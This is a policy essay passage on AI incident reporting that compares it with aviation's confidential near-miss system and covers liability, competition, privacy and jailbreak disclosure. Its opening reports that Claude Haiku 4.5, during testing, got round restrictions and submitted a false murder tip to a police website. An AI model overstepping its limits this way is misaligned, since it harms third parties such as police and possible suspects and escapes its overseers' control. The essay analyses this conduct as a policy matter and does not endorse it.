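Some events fall outside all these duties and schemes until a company chooses to disclose them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed this kind of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

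The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Their complaint is reasonable even though the tip did no known damage. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and the police had no way to know that it came from an AI model.

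No reporting law clearly applied. The tip injured nobody, which rules out most of California's definition, and there is no sign that Claude deceived Anthropic in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU's definition requires serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and a tip in a spam folder probably caused neither. The Forum's agreement mentions model autonomy only as a capability that could cause large-scale harm.

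A stricter deadline might not have helped much either, because these deadlines start when the company learns of the event. Suppose the company took 55 days to notice the tip and another five to tell the police. A 72-hour rule would have saved two days. To shorten the first 55 days, the company would have had to search its own test records sooner. A log of blocked requests would have been a poor place to look, since Claude did submit the tip. The company would have done better to look for cases in which a model met a restriction and then continued by another route.

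Telling other companies early could also have been useful, because any that let models browse the real internet during tests had reason from July to check their own logs for similar behaviour. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### What aviation does differently

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

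The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards and publishes what it learns. The system has collected more than two million reports.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Pilots therefore lose very little by reporting, and the FAA can still punish the most serious violations.

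AI companies don't have a similar bargain. California's SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's emergency office, but nothing in the law stops the attorney general from using a report to seek a fine. A company that reports a near miss voluntarily also gets no general protection against lawsuits. Only a law can reliably stop a regulator or a court from using a report, so companies can't solve this among themselves. In October 2026, the White House and leading AI companies released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but it is voluntary, so it can't give companies immunity for what they report.

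Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name or flight number could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a description of a biology filter that falls back to an older model could easily identify one of them. In aviation, individual pilots, controllers and mechanics also file reports, whereas AI reporting mostly depends on companies choosing to report. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers.

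The biggest difference is that AI companies have adversaries. An attacker who reads about an unfixed jailbreak can use it the same day, whereas publishing a warning about a mountain doesn't make it more dangerous to pilots. An AI version of NASA's system would therefore need to delay some publications or send them only to companies that could fix the problem. It would be less open than aviation's system, but still much more useful than the practice in 1974, when each airline warned only its own pilots.

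### Liability, competition, privacy and exposed weaknesses

Fear of liability is probably the strongest reason companies don't share incidents. A memo describing how a jailbreak worked could become the main evidence in a later lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also doesn't want voluntary sharing to trigger a duty to file a formal report, since companies would then share less.

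Legislators could bar the use of a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, but they should protect only the report and not the underlying logs. Otherwise, a company could hide damaging records by attaching them to a report, and the families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge would have had a much harder case to make. The aviation system has a similar limit, because radar data remains available after someone files a report with NASA.

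The Forum also objects to deadlines set as if a company already knew the cause of an incident, because rushed reports are often wrong. The EU's code sensibly calls for a short initial report by the deadline, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. It prohibits competitors from using safety meetings to fix prices or agree to shut out a customer. But US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law, and the Forum's limits on what members share and how they use it follow similar reasoning. Telling a competitor that a certain prompt defeats its filter carries little legal risk. An agreement among all six companies to refuse the same biology questions would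 be riskier because it would leave customers with fewer alternatives.

Sharing the names of banned users raises both competition and privacy problems. Suppose one company shares 1,000 banned email addresses, and 100 of the bans were mistakes. If five other companies automatically ban every match, up to 100 innocent people could lose access to six services. Winning an appeal at the first company wouldn't necessarily restore the other five accounts. Lantern's rule that a signal is only a clue is a good safeguard if companies actually investigate. They should also tell each other when they reverse a ban.

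Companies can usually protect privacy when they share a jailbreak, because another provider needs only the wording that got past the filter, not the user's name or the rest of the conversation. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a model. It protected companies from liability and antitrust claims when they shared signs of a cyberattack, and required them to remove personal information that wasn't directly related to the threat. However, Congress gave the law an expiry date, and it isn't clear that every jailbreak would count as a cyber threat.

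Disclosing a weakness is dangerous, but companies can also use that danger as a convenient reason for secrecy. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that developers often give outside researchers no clear way to reach the right team, so its contributors had to rely on personal contacts. It contrasts Anthropic's tightly restricted programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the company's much more open one for cybersecurity, and attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension.

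That may well explain the timing, but there is also a safety reason to treat the two areas differently. A software company can often fix a vulnerability after someone reports it, whereas nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon once they are public. A researcher could still disclose the failure without revealing the instructions, by giving the full prompt to the developer and a government tester and publishing only the date, the model, the severity level and whether the developer had fixed the problem. Other companies would then know to test their own filters, and attackers wouldn't learn what to type.
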